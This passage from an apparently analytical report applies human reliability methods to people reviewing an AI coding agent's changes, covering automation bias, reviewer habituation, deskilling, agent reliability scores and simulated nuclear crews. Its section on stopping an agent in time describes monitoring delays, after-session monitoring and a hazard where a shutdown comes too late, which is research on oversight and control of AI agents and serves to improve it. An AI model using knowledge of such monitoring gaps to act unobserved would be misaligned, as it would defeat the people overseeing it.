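The first quantity, d′, is the reviewer's ability to tell faulty changes from good ones, and at 0 the reviewer might as well toss a coin. The second, c, is the position of the threshold, and a higher value means a more lenient reviewer. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 changes in each of two months and 50 are faulty each time:

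| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| d′ | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | 0.25 + 1.48 = 1.73 |
| Threshold c | 0 | 0.61 |
| Faulty changes missed | 10 | 20 |
| Good changes rejected | 190 | about 67 |
| Changes approved | 770 | about 903 |

Approvals rise from 77% to 90% although the model is the same, and twice as many faults get through. A manager might mistake the rise in approvals for an improvement in the model. The reviewer recognises faults about as well as before (with only 50 faulty changes a month, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.2, so the small rise isn't evidence of improvement), but the reviewer's threshold for rejecting a change has risen. A course on spotting faults would therefore not address the problem, and the manager would do better to find out why rejecting a change has become less attractive. Gaube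 and colleagues include the perceived costs of errors and interventions among the factors that shape how a supervisor interprets a cue.

In the second month the reviewer rejected about 123 fewer good changes and missed 10 more faulty ones. The lenient threshold was better for the company if a missed fault did less harm than about twelve wrongful rejections.

Lijo proposes a similar figure for time, the break-even defect cost, which divides the minutes a tool saves per task by the extra faults it lets through per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra faults per hundred tasks is worth using only if a fault takes less than 600 minutes to fix. He applies the measure to an experiment in which researchers gave consultants a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, the consultants took 37.7 minutes and 84.5% got it right. With GPT-4 and an overview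 of prompting, they took 26.2 minutes and 60% got it right. The break-even defect cost was about 47 minutes per wrong answer, and a client who acted on a wrong answer could easily lose more than that.

The usual calculation of d′ assumes that good and faulty changes produce equally spread impressions. If the spreads differ, moving the threshold can also change d′, and this can't be detected from one pair of rates. Perfect scores are also a problem, because z(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people told AI teammates from human ones, used the standard correction of adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of cases. With this correction, two reviewers who catch every fault can get different values of d′ because one was tested on more faults. Catching 20 out of 20 gives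 a corrected hit rate of 20.5/21 and a z of 1.98, while catching 10 out of 10 gives a z of 1.69.

Researchers also disagree about what to call a hit. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means accepting correct advice and a false alarm means accepting incorrect advice, so a supervisor's missed errors count as false alarms. If a hit instead means catching an error, d′ stays the same but c changes sign. The paper's rates also cover only cases where the person first disagreed with the AI, so they are a poor estimate of a reviewer's overall miss rate.

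*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models acting as overseers, counts rejected errors as hits, as in the refund example. It explains this convention using a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 58%, which means that the overseer misses one error in a hundred but also rejects more than half of the correct recommendations. The paper also measures "right-reason hits", for which the overseer must name the requirement that the recommendation violated. This check is useful because a reviewer who rejects the refund change for its variable names has stopped the fault by luck, and could miss the next fault if the variables are better named.

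### Planted faults and audits

Measuring any of these rates requires knowing which changes were faulty. In ordinary work, the company learns about the faults its reviewers caught and some of those that later caused trouble. It could recheck a random sample of approved changes, but in the first month above only 10 of the 770 were faulty, so a sample of 100 would contain about one. Planting faults takes less work. Someone who knows the code inserts errors into a few of the agent's changes, counts how many the reviewers reject, and removes the rest before release.

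Measured detection rates depend on which errors researchers plant. In an experiment by Lijo, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. Some drafts contained one wrong figure, such as a number from the wrong quarter or one with two digits swapped. The AI reviewer caught 89% of the errors in which a figure was replaced with another company's figure from the same brief, probably because the same number then appeared twice. It caught between 44% and 67% of the other kinds. A test made up mainly of duplicated figures would have overstated the reviewer's ability to catch the other errors, about half of which it missed.

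Planted faults can overstate detection for other reasons. People tend to invent recognisable errors, whereas a model's own mistakes are as fluent as its correct work. Reviewers who know about the test may read more carefully. Tests also usually contain far more faults than normal work does, and people searching images miss rare targets more often than common ones. Unusually subtle planted faults can instead understate detection. The remedy is to compare detection rates for planted and natural faults. Lijo planned to do this, but the model that wrote the drafts made no errors in 140 briefs.

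The 140 clean briefs still give an upper limit on the model's error rate. If the true rate is q, the chance that n independent checks all come out clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 140 checks, the bound is about 2.1% at 95% confidence. The same calculation gave the 19% limit for the fourteen simulator crews in the previous section. To show that fewer than 1% of approved changes are faulty, the company would need about 300 clean audits in a row. If one audit finds a fault, the bound for the same number of audits rises to nearly 5/n.

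The rule also assumes that the auditor finds every fault. If the auditor misses one fault in five, 140 clean audits support a bound of about 2.6%. Lijo adds that his briefs came from only 20 sets of filings, so treating them as 140 independent checks overstates the evidence.

His experiment also recorded why errors got through. The reviewer could see the source figures only by looking them up one line at a time, and the software counted the lookups. In one comparison, 30% of the drafts were wrong. When the prompt stated the true rate, no errors got through. When it stated a rate of 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups, out of a possible nine, than with the true rate, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. A third version also stated 3% but added that such claims were unverified, and 17.5% went out wrong. Across the three versions, the reviewer corrected the error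 every time after looking up a line that exposed it, and all 16 missed errors came from reviews in which no such line was looked up. A log of the lines a reviewer opened can therefore show whether the reviewer didn't check a wrong figure or checked it and accepted it, which a miss rate can't show.

Average lookup counts can also be misleading. The average rose smoothly as the error rate stated in the prompt rose, but 96% of reviews checked either nothing or everything. At a stated error rate of 5%, 54% of reviews checked every line. An average of around five lookups would suggest moderate checking, which hardly any review did. The experiment shows what to measure in people but not how they behave, because it used one model whose prompt stated the price of a lookup and of a missed error.

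In Lijo's mathematical model of checking, the miss rate depends on how long the reviewer checks. A reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find a fault that is present, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). A fault takes R minutes to repair if it is caught and adds c minutes if it is missed. The average total time is lowest when the reviewer checks for κ × ln(q/q†) minutes, where q is the share of faulty drafts and q† = κ/(c − R). If q is below q†, checking takes more time than it saves on average.

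With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, q† is about 0.85%. Suppose 10% of the agent's drafts are faulty. The best policy is to check each draft for 12.3 minutes, which misses 8.5% of the faults. If a better agent lowers the share of faulty drafts to 2%, the best policy is to check each for 4.3 minutes, which misses 42% of the faults. In both cases, 0.85% of all drafts go out faulty. A manager would see reviews get much shorter and the miss rate rise fivefold, and might blame the reviewer even though shorter reviews are a sensible response to a better agent.

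The model assumes at most one fault per draft, no false alarms and a reviewer who knows the true error rate. Under other assumptions about how people search, the constant 0.85% holds only roughly or not at all. But the example shows that readers can't interpret a miss rate without also knowing the AI's error rate and the time spent on review.

### Reliability measures for models

For the agent, the deployer can repeat a task as often as it likes and change one condition at a time. Rabanser and colleagues turn this into scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better. Five of their twelve measures bear most directly on operating conditions:

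| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Fault robustness | Accuracy when tools fail ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Environment robustness | Accuracy when data and tool formats change ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Prompt robustness | Accuracy when the instruction is reworded ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
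| Calibration | 1 − the average gap between stated confidence and success rate across bands of confidence, weighted by the number of tasks in each band |

The consistency score is 1 minus the ratio of the variance in an agent's results to the largest possible variance, which is 0.25 and occurs at a success rate of one half. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so it scores 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36. With only five runs, chance tends to make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but over five runs it scores 0.2 on average.

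Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on 60 tasks and gets 75% of them right, then states 60% confidence on 40 tasks and gets 60% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0. The first group makes up 60% of the tasks, so the calibration score is 1 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.91.

The robustness ratios can make a large increase in failures look small. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, and its failures rise from 20% to 28% of tasks. An agent whose accuracy falls from 98% to about 88% also scores 0.9, but its failures rise about sixfold, from 2% to about 12% of tasks. A condition's multiplier for a model would have to describe this change in failures.

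Rabanser and colleagues ran each of the 15 models five times on GAIA's 165 general assistant tasks, which involve web browsing, files and code. For customer service, they used the airline part of τ-bench and kept only 26 of its 50 tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Those errors had distorted accuracy scores and also made agents look overconfident when their correct solutions were marked wrong. To test rewording, the researchers had GPT-4o write five versions of each instruction, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. To test changed formats, they renamed fields and rewrote dates and times.

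In the fault test, every tool call had a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout or a server error. Most models scored close to 1. However, in the published pseudocode, the software around the tool retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive attempts. All three attempts fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, so only about 2% of all calls return a failure to the agent. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent would cope with a database that stays down for an hour.

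Rewording had more effect on GAIA than on τ-bench, where most leading models lost little accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to the narrow choice of actions in customer service. An agent that slightly misreads a web research task can follow a different search strategy and get further from the task with each step. They also found that agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in varying order, which makes it harder for a supervisor to learn what a normal session looks like. In customer service, the most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

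For a supervisor with limited time, the most useful score may be discrimination, the chance that an agent states higher confidence on a task it got right than on one it got wrong. An agent that states 70% confidence on everything and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the supervisor choose what to check. Newer models are better calibrated, but their discrimination has not improved noticeably on GAIA. It has generally improved on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, yet for most models, picking the high-confidence answers still did no better than picking at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A reviewer who skips the changes an agent is sure about would be relying on confidence scores that were mostly noise on these customer-service tasks.

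Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks were narrow, that they used a single scaffold for each, that a language model judged the rule violations, and that switching off sampling randomness may have made agents look more reliable than they would be in use. They also don't present the scores as failure probabilities. In engineering, reliability is the probability of working without failure for a given period under given conditions, and they argue that nobody has yet defined the failures, the mix of tasks or the conditions well enough to calculate it for AI agents. An analyst therefore can't treat a fault-robustness score of 0.95 as a 5% error rate in the basic relation.

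### Simulated crews

Error counts from real crews are scarce and expensive, so some researchers have tried to generate them with language models. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the control rooms during the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl. It examines team failures, such as juniors keeping quiet in front of a superior, which most human reliability methods have no way to calculate.

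In each simulation, DeepSeek-V3.2 plays three named members of the historical crew, with high, medium and low authority. The software reports what the plant is doing, then the three speak in turn, and each sees the whole conversation so far. Each round represents about ten minutes at Three Mile Island and two at Chernobyl. Afterwards the same model reads the transcript and scores five things, including how long the crew took to reach the right diagnosis, how much dissent went unheard and what share of its procedural decisions were wrong.

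A run passes if all the scores that apply to its accident fall within ranges taken from the historical record. For Three Mile Island, for example, the diagnosis must take between 100 and 170 minutes; the historical delay was 138 minutes. Of the 30 Three Mile Island runs, 23 produced a complete set of scores, and 10 of those passed (43.5%). Of the 20 Chernobyl runs, 19 were complete, and 10 of those passed (52.6%). Counting the incomplete runs as failures would lower the pass rates to 33% and 50%.

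Every complete run that failed did so on the share of wrong decisions, which ranged from 0 to 100% in both accidents. Xiao and colleagues attribute these failures to the model's scoring and treat the pass rates as conservative. Their explanation may be right, but it assumes that the conversations were realistic and the scorer was unreliable. Human experts could test this by scoring the same transcripts, and the researchers suggest expert review of borderline cases as a future improvement.

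A more serious problem with the scores that did match is that every reported run used a moderator, which is another copy of the model. After each round, the moderator compares what the crew members said with their roles and with what the historical crew did at that stage. If a character suggests the right diagnosis too early, abandons the historical misunderstanding or challenges a superior, the moderator adds a hidden note to that character's instructions for the next round. In pilot runs without the moderator, the simulated crews found the correct diagnosis or began recovery well before the real ones had.

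The average simulated delay in the passing runs was 134.8 minutes, within 2.3% of history, and Xiao and colleagues offer this as their strongest quantitative evidence. But the moderator's job was to stop the crew from solving the problem ahead of the historical timetable. A delay close to the historical one is what a working moderator would produce, whether or not the simulation captures anything about how crews think. The same applies to the silent juniors, since the moderator corrected characters who spoke up. (The precision also means little when one round lasts ten minutes.)

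Xiao and colleagues defend the moderator as a stand-in for the norms and social pressures that affect real operators but don't appear in a transcript. Real crews do work under such pressures, but the moderator's corrections depend on the historical record, whereas no pressure in the control room at Three Mile Island depended on knowing that the crew would take 138 minutes. They also point out that the moderator intervened less often in the Chernobyl runs, where the roles had a stricter hierarchy. This suggests that the role descriptions account for some of the behavior in the runs, although the researchers wrote those from the historical record too.

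A fairer test would run without the moderator, or give it only general rules about rank and procedure, and would simulate an incident that neither the researchers nor the moderator had used to set those rules. It should also include incidents in which the crew recovered in time, because a simulation that always produces silence and delay would match any disaster. Until someone runs such a test, the pilot runs are more informative about whether simulated crews can replace human ones. In those runs, the uncorrected model made different mistakes from the people it was playing, so researchers can't derive multipliers for human crews from its error counts.

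## Training and experience

The reviewer of the refund change could lack training in three ways. They may not know that refunds exclude delivery charges. A briefing on refund policy would fix that. They may know the rule, but not that the agent's summaries sound equally confident whether its changes are good or bad. A course on language models might teach them this. Or they may have been able to write the refund function a year ago, but have since lost the habit of working it out because the agent always has a version ready. In that case, they need regular work without the agent.

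SPAR-H combines all of this into a single factor for experience and training. But the evidence is much better for some kinds of training than for others, and a deployer with a limited training budget has to choose between them.

### Knowledge of the task

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants recruited through Prolific on decisions about tutoring. Some participants saw AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. When a wrong suggestion appeared as only a label, the tutors answered incorrectly 66.0% of the time and the lay participants 75.5%. The tutors also did better on average across all the ways of presenting the suggestions.

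The tutors' miss rate was only about one-eighth lower than the lay participants', whereas SPAR-H halves the error probability for a highly experienced person. Some of the tutors' advantage may come from taking more care over tutoring questions rather than from knowledge. On the questions that the AI got wrong, a control group that saw no suggestions made significantly fewer errors, so the wrong advice led people into mistakes that many of them would have avoided on their own.

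### Teaching people how the AI fails

Under the AI Act, supervisors of high-risk systems must be able to remain aware of automation bias. This requirement is useful only if awareness makes people less prone to the bias, and a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 came close to testing whether it does. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. About 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

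In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, graders who did not know which group a physician belonged to gave an average reasoning score of 84.9% to the group with sound advice and 73.3% to the group with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the sound-advice group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. These averages cover all six cases, although the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If it did not lower scores on the other three, the adjusted gap in reasoning scores on the affected cases was about 28 points.

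The trial can't show whether training works. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that every participant had taken the course. Trained physicians still made errors, but untrained ones might have done much worse, or no worse. The gap in scores between the groups also overstates the harm of following bad advice, because the comparison group had correct recommendations for every case. A physician who ignored the flawed recommendations and reasoned alone would probably have scored lower than that group too.

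Later trials mostly leave the same question open. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* covers 60 physicians, all of them trained. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a colour-coded rating of the recommendation, derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The course had evidently left room for improvement, but the trial tested the cues, so it can't show what the course itself achieved.

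To measure the effect of a course, researchers would have to assign people at random to take it or not, and give both groups the same mixture of sound and flawed advice. They would need the sound advice to tell whether the course had improved people's judgment or only made them reject more advice of both kinds.

A course on AI may also address only part of the problem. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. If people defer to advice in general, knowing how language models fail would help less than routinely forming a judgment before looking at the advice. Sánchez recommends this routine, though he presents the idea behind it as an untested framework.

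### Losing the skill, or never acquiring it

A supervisor who can do the task unaided is better able to notice the AI's errors and omissions. Routine use of the AI may weaken supervisors' own skill, because they get less practice at whatever it does for them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen during the search. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

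Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Once introduced, the software ran on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and the drop remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

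However, a detection rate also falls when fewer patients have adenomas, and the flow of patients changed when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres then had room for more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the extra work could have lowered detection because doctors were more tired or had less time. He added that new technology often brings other changes to the work, which the study did not measure. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

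Budzyń and colleagues list the change in patient numbers as a limitation of their study. They also report that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with the software on, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. They take this as a warning that randomised trials of detection software will overstate its benefit if doctors in the no-AI group have already got worse through using AI on other days. But the same figures would appear if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

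*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

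| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (more than 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The three less experienced doctors with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of the 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the 36.3% is weak evidence of a lasting gain. Adjusted for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before the software was introduced (odds ratio 1.03). Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither lost nor gained unaided skill.

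But their data do not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio could plausibly be as low as 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, close to the drop in Poland. The measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, which an inattentive doctor may be more likely to miss.

The two studies may both be right, because they looked at doctors at different stages. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without the software, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. As Pedersen and colleagues suggest, the effect may wear off after doctors stop using the software. In that case the effect would be more a habit of waiting for the marker than a loss of skill, though it is still bad for patients on days without the software.

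van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction in a letter with the same title as the Polish study. Doctors who can rely on the software may spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. The letter treats this as unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. It recommends scheduled work with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their own study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials. Nobody has shown that AI-off practice lowers a supervisor's miss rate, but for the refund team an occasional review without the agent's summary would at least reveal a decline.

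People who learn a job with AI may never learn to do it unaided. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a randomised trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Access to a basic GPT-4 tutor raised students' performance on practice problems by 48%, but on a later exam without AI, those students scored 17% lower than students who had not had AI. The paper also reviews a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations across most of the dimensions measured.

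Experiments on learning to program suggest a similar pattern. *AI Cosmos* (2026) randomly assigned 54 learners to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that taught without giving complete solutions, or AI Cosmos, a system with the same restriction plus a workbench for writing, running and debugging code. The AI Cosmos group improved most, among learners with low starting scores and those with high ones. The workbench is the most likely reason it did better than the second group, since both had the same restriction. But each group had fewer than 20 learners, and the researchers were testing their own system, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

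*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examines a much larger group outside the laboratory, 10,419 users of the competitive programming site Codeforces between 2018 and 2025. Users whose practice records more strongly suggested that AI was doing the practice for them tended to improve more slowly. This pattern did not appear among users on the rosters of two major programming competitions, the ICPC and the IOI. The data are observational, so some users may have turned to AI because they were already struggling.

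AI assistance during training doesn't always do harm. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, link early training with detection software to better colonoscopies later, although they studied only six doctors. Trainees using detection software still have to steer the camera and judge what the marker shows, whereas students have little to practise if an AI tutor solves the equation for them. A company could give new reviewers similar practice by having them write down what is wrong with a change before they see the agent's assessment.

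### Whether experience lowers the miss rate

HEART multiplies the error rate by up to 17 for an unfamiliar task, and other human reliability methods also assume that experienced people make fewer errors. Experience here means experience of doing the task. A supervisor also gains experience of watching a particular AI, which may have the opposite effect.

Task experience seems to help when the AI is wrong. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

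| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct suggestions, the three groups performed almost equally well, so a test using only cases the AI got right would show hardly any benefit from experience. With wrong suggestions, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but were still wrong in over half of these cases. The ordering of the groups is more informative than the percentages because the AI was fictitious, its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the ratings.

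For experience of the AI itself, the closest evidence to the refund example comes from Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*. They studied reviews of pull requests, which are proposed code changes, written by AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. The changes came from public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The researchers selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these changes, 11,429 reviews in all, over about seven months. They put each person's reviews in order, divided them into tenths and pooled the results:

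| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviewer requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points, and comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%. Formal requests for changes fell by only 5.6 points, so most of the additional approvals replaced the third kind of review, in which reviewers comment without approving the change or requesting another version.

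The shift is smaller when Yu and colleagues compare the first and second halves of each person's reviews, with approvals rising from 30.1% to 36.8%. Among reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% did not change. The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to a growing backlog.

They then checked whether the reviewers had become more lenient overall, which would have raised approval rates for both agents' and human-written changes. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' changes and 37.8% of changes written by people in the same projects. By June, the rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, while the rate for agents' changes had risen to about ten points above that. However, this comparison covers the reviewers as a group, because only 26 had reviewed enough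 of the agents' changes in both periods for their individual rates to be compared over time.

The agents' changes did not get smaller over time, so a shift to smaller changes does not explain the rise in approval. Yu and colleagues also estimated, for each of 343 reviewers, whether approval depended on the number of reviews the person had done or on the date. Approval rose with the number of reviews for 65% of them and with the date for 46%. This favours experience as the cause, but the two effects are hard to separate because a person's review count also increases over time.

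Yu and colleagues weigh three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good results to trust the agents more. They may have approved changes they had doubts about because their backlog was growing. Or they may have become habituated, inspecting less after many uneventful approvals. The researchers favour habituation because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.556). They argue that reviewers who had only come to trust the agents more would have approved more changes but inspected them as thoroughly as before.

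That argument treats comments as a measure of inspection, but reviewers mostly comment when they have something to say. If the agents' code improved, a reviewer who read every line as carefully as before would also approve more and comment less. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the agents' code over time. They acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the code got better. The study therefore shows that reviewers' behaviour changed, but not that they missed more faults. A company could test for that by planting comparable faults in the code for a reviewer's early and late reviews and counting how many the reviewer misses.

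Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, auditing long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their approval rate alongside data on later defects. The defect data would help most, since they would show whether the extra trust was justified. Rotation may replace a reviewer who has grown used to the agent with one who knows less about the payments code, a drawback the mammography results make clear.

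### Training a person and training a model

The coding agent gets its equivalent of a professional education before release. The model first learns from a large body of text and code. In post-training, its developer gives it examples of good answers and has it attempt many tasks, reinforcing the attempts that people, other models or automatic tests score highly. All of this changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. The software company can sometimes pay for further training, but it mostly guides the agent through text that the agent reads in each session. This text might include worked examples of good changes to the refund code and procedures, such as an instruction to run the tests before proposing a change.

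A course improves one reviewer, who remembers most of it in later reviews but gradually forgets some. Post-training affects every copy of the agent, so all copies share any gap it leaves, and a second copy is a poor check on the first. Written procedures work only while they are in the text the agent reads. If someone deletes a line about delivery charges, the agent starts its next session without that instruction.

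The agent doesn't get rusty without practice, and it doesn't become complacent from one session to the next unless the scaffold gives it a record of earlier sessions. But it also learns nothing from six months of work on the payments code, so a scale that counts months of experience doesn't apply to it. Its abilities can still change overnight if the company switches to another model.

Rabanser and colleagues found that models' accuracy has improved much faster than their reliability. But successive models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't show how much post-training contributed. A cleaner test would be to run the same tasks repeatedly on versions of one model from before and after a single stage of post-training.

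The evidence on written instructions is more direct, because researchers can change one line and keep the model the same. In Lijo's experiment with financial briefs, a prompt that understated the error rate made the AI reviewer check less and miss more errors, but did not affect its ability to recognise one. A written procedure can therefore have some of the effect that managers want from training people to be diligent, and an inaccurate procedure can undo that effect. Some of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested lost accuracy when an instruction was rephrased with the same meaning, so the company should test a procedure again after someone edits the wording.

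Instructions are less effective at making a model ignore what it already knows. In Xiao and colleagues' simulations of nuclear accidents, the model solved the crew's problem too early unless a moderator held it back. Similarly, if a company asks a model to play a new reviewer to see which faults a beginner would miss, the model could catch those faults anyway.

The company can measure how a procedure affects the agent more easily than researchers can measure how a course affects physicians. It can give the agent the same hundred refund tasks with and without the procedure, run each version several times, and count the faulty changes. A physician can't unlearn the course before attempting the cases again, so a trial needs a separate untrained group.

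## Available time and workload

A reviewer who knows the payments code and how the agent tends to fail can still run out of time. They may have too little time to review a change, enough time for any one change but too many changes to review in a day, or they may spot the fault only after the refunds have left the company's account. Longer review slots make a crowded day worse, and neither longer slots nor extra reviewers will recover a payment that has already gone out.

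### Stopping an action in time

When an agent acts without waiting for approval, a supervisor can prevent the harm only if

detection time + decision time + intervention time < time until the harm is irreversible

Timing starts when the agent acts. Detection ends when a supervisor knows something is wrong, decision ends when someone orders a stop, and intervention ends when the stop takes effect.

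*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* includes a 30-minute monitoring delay in its model of a coding agent inside an AI company, and questions whether that is fast enough given how quickly the agent acts. The researchers took the figure from public descriptions of such monitoring and did not check it against operating data. They also note that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that examines sessions after they end. With that kind of monitoring, the length of the session adds to the delay. Some users let Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, work for more than forty minutes at a time, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

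Suppose the refund agent puts a wrong rule into effect ten minutes into a forty-minute session. The rule stays in effect for 75 minutes: 30 until the session ends, 30 for the monitor, 10 for the team to decide and 5 for the engineer to undo it. If the company sends refunds in a nightly batch, the team has time to spare, but if refunds leave at once, 75 minutes of wrong payments have gone out. The company could buy a faster monitor. It could also hold every refund until the evening, which gives the team more time to undo the rule before money leaves and needs no new technology. Monitoring after the fact is too slow for an action that takes seconds, such as deleting a customer table, so the company has to require approval first or keep a backup that makes the deletion reversible.

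A team that is fast enough on average can still intervene too late. If the team needs an average of 75 minutes, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, and the batch leaves after 90 minutes, it will be too late about 23% of the time, assuming a normal distribution. In IDHEAS-ECA, this probability is called Pₜ.

A working monitor doesn't guarantee that an agent will be stopped in time. In one hazard that the systems-thinking paper describes, the safety team orders a shutdown after the agent has already done damage. The warning may have waited in a queue, or the team may have understood it immediately but been delayed by the company's own approval procedure.

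### How many changes fit into a day

Reviewing 20 code changes at 15 minutes each takes five hours, and reviewing 40 takes ten. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer can therefore spend at most 12 minutes on each of the 40, and only with no breaks, meetings or code of their own to write. A reviewer who still has just five hours for the work can spend only seven and a half minutes on each.

Lijo's model of checking, with an average of five minutes to find a fault as before, gives a rough idea of the cost. The table assumes that 5% of changes are faulty and that a month has 20 working days:

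| Changes a day | Minutes per change | Miss rate | Faults missed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 5% | 1.0 |
| 40 | 12 | 9% | 3.6 |
| 40 | 7.5 | 22% | 8.9 |

Doubling the number of changes reviewed in the same five hours multiplies the missed faults by nine, because there are twice as many faults and the reviewer misses a larger share of them. The numbers are invented and the model leaves out tiredness, but both effects occur whenever more checking time improves detection.

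SPAR-H treats the same time pressure more crudely. Ten minutes would count as barely adequate time, which carries a multiplier of 10. At 12 minutes, an analyst has to choose between that multiplier and none.

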